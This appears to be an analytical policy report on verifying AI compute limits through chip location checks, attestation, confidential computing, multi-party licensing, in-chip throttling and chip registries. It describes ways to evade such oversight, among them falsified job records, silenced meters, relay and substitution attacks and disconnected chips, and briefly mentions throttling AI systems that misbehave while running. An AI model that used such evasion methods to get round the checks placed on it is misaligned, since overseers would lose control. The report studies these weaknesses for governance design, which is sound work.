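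Location is one of the claims that can be verified for a whole cluster by checking each chip, but a location requirement cannot replace the remote-access rule. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, location checks can correctly show every chip in Malaysia, where its owner said it would be, so the rental would not violate the Chip Security Act. But the remote-access rule would apply, because the rental totals 15.8 million TPP. With 700 chips, that rule would not apply unless the customer used more than half of the data center.

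If a distributor smuggles 1,000 chips from Malaysia to China, no cloud provider checks the buyer's identity, but a location check could expose the move, or at least show that the chips had stopped responding. Location reports would also help with the list of chips that every total depends on. An operator's count of the chips it rents to Chinese customers is more useful if NVIDIA can confirm how many chips are in the data center.

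Infobae points out that the bill would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require every advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. The issuer could refuse a licence to a smuggled chip, but to limit a customer who rents legally from ten providers, it would also need the providers' customer records.

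## Which layer has to be trusted for each kind of limit

A limit that depends on cloud providers' customer records is only as reliable as those records. Limits on location or model identity depend less on the layers above the chip.

### What each layer can add up

The server is the lowest layer that combines several chips. Its main processor can collect signed reports from eight accelerators, and software on a server with recent chips could also check a complete model by hashing it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) puts the usable memory of a B200 at 183 gigabytes, so eight of them hold about 1,460 gigabytes, enough for the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3's weights. But no server has a record of which other servers are working on the same training run.

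A rack's switches show which 72 accelerators share its fast links, but those 72 are a small part of a frontier run. A B200 is rated at about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so a rack of 72, running at the same share of peak speed as in the earlier examples, would need nearly five years to perform 10^25 operations. Finishing in 90 days would take about 20 racks, and no single rack contains evidence that the 20 worked together.

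The network card carries the traffic between racks, so it is the lowest layer with evidence of that traffic, but each card has only part of the evidence and somebody has to combine the parts. The cluster scheduler normally assigns machines to jobs, so it is the lowest layer that can show which job a machine was working on. However, its logs are ordinary files that an administrator can edit, and large customers may run their own scheduler.

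The data-center operator can compare the scheduler's logs with power readings, switch records and bills, but only for its own sites. A registry or an inspector can cover several owners, but depends on them for most of its information.

| Limit on | Lowest layer that can observe it | What has to be trusted there | Failures needed for a false result to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | The operator, if the whole run stays with one operator; otherwise a registry that joins several operators' records | Job records, customer identities and a complete list of chips | One person who falsifies a job record, or about 6,800 of 10,000 chip meters if the verifier charges every operation to one model |
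| Cluster size | The operator's map of the whole network, or the issuer of a closed group's membership list | Connection lists from every switch, or the issuer's signing key | One omitted switch, one dishonest issuer, or one altered chip in each group that the developer wants to join |
| Model identity | The server or rack that holds a complete copy of the weights | The software that hashes the weights and the firmware beneath it | One altered server to hide a swapped model on it; none if the other model runs on an undeclared server |
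| Location | The chip, together with timing servers at known places | The chip's private key, and the servers' clocks and positions | One stolen key for each chip that moves; none for a chip that nobody listed |

The last column is inferred from the designs and from the example of the developer with 10,000 chips, not from tests. Those chips perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If a verifier counts all of those operations toward one model, the developer has to stop about 6,800 meters from reporting to get the total under 10^25, or make every meter report less than a third of the true count. If the verifier accepts the developer's account of which chips served which model, one employee can get under 10^25 by entering ten job names for a single run, even if every meter is accurate.

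### What attestation covers by late 2026

For several years, attestation on NVIDIA's accelerators was mostly useful for one chip at a time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that H100s exchanged data over NVLink without protection, so secure traffic between them had to pass through the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that its H100 test machine did not support confidential computing with several GPUs.

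Blackwell chips can encrypt their NVLink traffic, and Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on speed using a server with eight B200s. Intel's processor starts a virtual machine whose memory the operator cannot read, and signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. The GPUs add their own reports and release their session keys only after the whole chain of signatures is verified. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their speed when answering questions. Training on all eight chips slowed by 10 to 13 percent, which Asad and Grunseid attribute entirely to encrypted traffic between the chips.

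That is more than the 5 percent extra cost that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept under regulation. It is also well above the 3 percent they calculated for NVLink encryption, though that estimate is a share of arithmetic capacity, not lost time. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and measured speed but did not test whether the protection would resist an attacker.

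NVIDIA's next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment (hardware that shields running software from the machine's owner). NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and the links between them. The main processor also had to change. NVIDIA lists confidential computing as supported on Vera but not on its predecessor, Grace.

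A rule about training compute would need more than a signed measurement, which describes the software at launch, because a training run can last for months. Suppose a developer uses 20 racks and replaces one of them after 30 days. Both the old rack and its replacement can pass attestation when they start, but a verifier cannot tell from their reports whether they worked on the same weights. The verifier would have to keep every report and connect it to the checkpoints that passed from one rack to the other.

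Work outside the rack is also harder to cover. In a June 2026 conference talk, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), announced that they would present a method for confidential computing across several machines. They listed binding separate components into one trusted system, to prevent relay and substitution attacks, as one of the unsolved problems. In a relay attack, a machine forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine chip somewhere else and returns that chip's answer. In a substitution attack, the owner swaps in a different component. Without secure binding, 72 valid signatures show that 72 genuine chips exist, but not that they are in the same rack. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, which they consider structurally harder to protect.

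Confidential computing also leaves the operator with less evidence for telling training from other work. NVIDIA's profiling software turns off its detailed tracing in this mode because the traces could leak protected data. Petrie and Aarne note that the mode also blocks outside devices from reading a chip's memory directly, which might have been one way to add a monitor to existing machines. The operator can still use its bills and electricity meters, since Asad and Grunseid found that energy use stayed the same or fell slightly.

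### Why operators may be enough within one country

Heim and colleagues proposed using cloud companies as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Their proposal relies on the fact that operators already have most of the records and can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Ansari describes a related proposal by Janet Egan and Heim in which operators add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without reading the customer's code or data. If a warning were set at half of 10^25 operations, a customer running 1,000 H100s at the usual speed would trigger it after about 145 days.

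A single false job record can mislead a regulator who has only the operator's word. Within one country, the regulator can usually also compare the operator's books with the electricity company's bills and the chip seller's invoices, question employees under oath, and prosecute. The operator would have to get several independent companies to lie, or hope that nobody compares the records. Cooperation could still fail in other ways, and Ansari notes that nobody has tested how accurate operators' reports remain when a customer tries to deceive them. But domestic regulators accept similar risks with tax returns.

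These checks are much weaker between rival states, because one government can order the operator, the electricity company and the auditors to produce matching false records. The other side could send its own inspectors, but the host government may fear that they will copy models or learn military secrets. Petrie and Aarne conclude that there may be no entity that all parties would trust with such deep access to their AI programmes.

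### What rival states could trust instead

Petrie and Aarne propose putting a trusted device on every accelerator's data path. The design would be open source so that experts from each side could look for backdoors. The device could check compliance with the rules without sending the developer's data to an inspector. The parties would then have to trust whoever makes the devices and issues their keys, rather than the operator's staff.

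If the checking processor is built into the accelerator, nobody can divert chips from the supply chain before it is added. But this requires the accelerator maker's cooperation and does nothing for chips already in use. A separate device can be added to existing machines, but an owner may find it easier to disconnect.

Ansari does not think the hardware has to be impossible to break into. He distinguishes attackers by their resources: companies would mostly look for software flaws, better-funded groups could disturb a chip's voltage to make a check fail, and states could open chips in a laboratory and probe or rewire their circuits. Laboratory attacks take time for each chip, and he thinks it implausible that even a state would attack thousands this way. He therefore recommends inspections and hardware that keeps evidence of tampering, an approach the International Atomic Energy Agency uses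 for nuclear material.

This argument is much stronger for operation counts than for connection limits, because a state would have to alter thousands of chips to falsify the counts but might defeat a connection limit by altering ten. Ansari also warns that a state could plant a flaw in the design or at the factory. A single compromised design team could then affect every chip in a production run without leaving signs of tampering on any of them.

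Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose to overlap several kinds of evidence. They describe six layers, based on their reading of the literature and 18 expert interviews:

- Security features built into the chips could log what the chips do.
- Devices on the network could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with declared work.
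- Sensors for power and other physical signals could check whether the declared work accounts for a data center's full capacity.
- Whistleblower programmes could protect and reward employees who report violations.
- Inspectors could interview employees and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies could search for violations without the other side's help.

Each layer has different weaknesses, so a violation that gets past one may not get past another. If three independent layers each had a 30 percent chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. But the layers are only partly independent. Chip features, network devices and power sensors all need a list of the sites where someone should install or check them, so all three miss a data center that is not on the list. The layers that rely on people can work without such a list. Baker and colleagues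 think that states could also set these up soonest, while the technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until much more research is done.

The number of people who know about a violation then matters more than the number of chips. If each of 200 insiders had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent, compared with 18 percent for 20 insiders. A government could lower every insider's chance of reporting at once by threatening the insiders' families. Baker and colleagues say that the effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

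### Approval by several parties

If no single party is trustworthy enough to issue keys or change the rules, a device could require signatures from several. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the checking processor accepts a new rule only if enough of the parties named in advance have signed it. The required signatures can differ by type of update, and an update can change who must approve later ones.

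Suppose five governments hold keys and any three can approve a change. A false approval would then require three governments to collude or lose their keys, and blocking a legitimate change would require three to refuse. If all five must sign, forging an approval becomes very difficult, but any one government can block a change. With only two rival powers, both would have to sign, so each would have a veto. If chips needed a fresh licence every few weeks, either power could use its veto to stop the other's data centers. The parties could avoid this by requiring both signatures only to change a rule, and letting the chips continue under the old rule if they disagree.

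Signatures also do not make a count correct. If all five governments rely on the same operator's ledger, one false entry misleads all five, and they will approve a licence they should have refused. Each signatory needs its own evidence, or at least a ledger that several of them keep separately and compare.

Ansari rates this kind of control over training runs as speculative and found no prototype of it. Designers would have to decide who keeps the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what happens to a waiting training run if a signatory does not respond. Waiting for approval matters less if a run lasts for months and needs approval only at the start.

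### Measuring above the chip, enforcing inside it

A chip cannot calculate the total for a cluster, but it can slow down or stop once an outside party has calculated it. For example, Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip's next licence could depend on whether auditors have received evidence that its recent work followed the rules.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed a response inside the chip to AI systems that misbehave while running, one less drastic than switching off the whole chip. They deliberately left detecting the misbehaviour to others. Their design restricts on-chip memory in four ways: it can reduce the size of the shared L2 cache, add delay to it, cut its bandwidth, or limit how often each processing core reads its own local memory. They also considered slowing the chip's clocks, but found that this affects other kinds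 of work too broadly.

In tests on a simulated A100, an older NVIDIA accelerator, cutting a resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 percent. Extra cache delay slowed the step in which a model writes its answer but barely affected the step in which it reads the question, while a smaller cache did the reverse. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. The mechanisms would need fewer than about 10,000 additional one-bit storage circuits, a tiny number for such a chip.

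This result only partly supports the division of labour. The simulations used programs for running models, so it is unclear how much the same limits would slow training. No one has built the mechanism in silicon. An 80 percent cut also delays a training run without capping it. The developer with 10,000 chips would still reach 10^25 operations, but after 145 days instead of 29. A regulator who wanted to enforce a limit on total operations would have to stop the chips or use the extra time to intervene in person.

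The outside party that sends the signal also has to be trusted. Ma and Forzani require the chip to verify the signal cryptographically, which prevents outsiders from forging it. But an owner could block the signal by disconnecting the machine, and the chip would then continue at full speed. A chip that needs a licence, by contrast, eventually stops if it receives nothing. That is safer for the regulator, but an honest owner's chip could also stop if their network fails.

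### Privacy and the power to switch off chips

Checking different limits requires different amounts of private information. For total compute, a regulator needs chip-hours, dates and customer identities, which reveal a company's size and partners but not its data. For model identity, somebody needs either a proof about the weights or the weights themselves, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Ansari cites warnings that compute monitoring can expose personal and commercial information, and that European data-protection law complicates sharing records between the EU and the United States. He thinks techniques that keep data hidden always weaken verification somewhat.

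Location reports from chips reveal less than most of the alternatives and do not require any ability to turn a chip off, but NVIDIA has treated location tracking and kill switches as related. Transformer reported that Chinese authorities questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips after Congress took up location tracking, and that the company feared losing the trust of customers abroad. In August 2025, NVIDIA said that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

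This is a strong argument against a secret backdoor. It applies less directly to a published licensing scheme that buyers know about and experts can examine. Such a scheme would still have a signing key, though, and whoever stole it could issue false licences. Even without the key, an attacker who disrupted the licence service could eventually stop every chip that depends on it. Requiring several signatures reduces the risk of theft but increases the risk of interruption.

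The political objection would remain even if the engineering were perfect. Most advanced chips come from a few countries, so the ability to disable them would give those countries, above all the United States, power over everyone else's data centers. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and cannot remotely shut down their reactors. Even checking compliance without enforcing it can raise the same objection. He reports that Petrie and colleagues think their original idea of fully automatic compliance checking on the device is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty. Within a country, corrupt officials could use a chip registry against opponents, and large AI companies could press for rules that keep smaller competitors out.

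A limit on total compute does not need a remote switch, because a regulator can fine a company or a treaty partner can withdraw after a violation. These responses come later than an automatic stop but require much less hardware. Baker and colleagues advise particular caution with any verification tool that can also enforce, and suggest that several parties approve each enforcement action.

### Chips that no layer counts

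Every total depends on a list of chips, and the easiest place to start that list is the factory. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen facilities could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so a registry could record each chip before it is sold. Owners would then report each sale, move and retirement. Ansari also mentions circuits that identify a chip by tiny random manufacturing differences. These circuits would make serial numbers harder to copy, but they need more research.

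The largest working inventory of this kind may be NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, which uses a program on the owner's servers to report on the chips' condition. Once a day it checks the attestation of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, a check NVIDIA does not offer for the H100 generation. NVIDIA introduced the service as optional, but on 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies) outside the United States to use it to provide location information for US government audits. The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

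The service works best for owners who want to cooperate. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), one reseller said his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval for GPUs. A smuggler would not install it, and a missing report could mean a stolen chip, a broken server or a failed network. NVIDIA says it will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Its May 2026 description of the service explains how the integrity check works, but not how NVIDIA verifies a location. A regulator would also have to trust NVIDIA, and lawmakers were examining the company's record on diversion that week.

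Timed signals could provide location evidence that depends less on the owner. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen timing servers would be enough, for less than $1 million over several years. Transformer cites another estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Either sum is small compared with the trade it is meant to stop. Transformer reports a *Financial Times* finding that $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips secretly reached China within three months. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 33,000 chips, which could perform 10^25 operations in nine days.

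None of these sources estimates the total number of smuggled chips. Transformer quotes Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, as saying that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 and often pass through shell companies that later disappear. Epoch's figures give a different kind of upper limit, the roughly 3.4 million chips left after subtracting those it traced to known companies and those it attributed to China. Smaller companies and unknown owners hold these remaining chips, and most of them may be in legal use.

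A developer could pass 10^25 operations in 90 days with about 3,200 H100s, roughly one in a thousand of those 3.4 million. A registry can therefore be more than 99.9 percent complete and still miss enough chips for a forbidden run, if one developer holds the missing chips. Unlisted chips scattered among thousands of owners matter much less, so Koopmanschap and Barten's work on finding large sites complements a registry. Inspectors would look for any concentration of chips that the registry does not list.

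The version of the Chip Security Act in the defense package would require exported chips to have either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland. An inventory depends on the owner's reports and a location check depends on the chip's response, so an owner can evade both by disconnecting the chip, until someone visits. Neither would cover chips made by Chinese companies, and a registry that begins at Taiwanese, South Korean and American factories would also omit them. Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its AI chip production in 2026.
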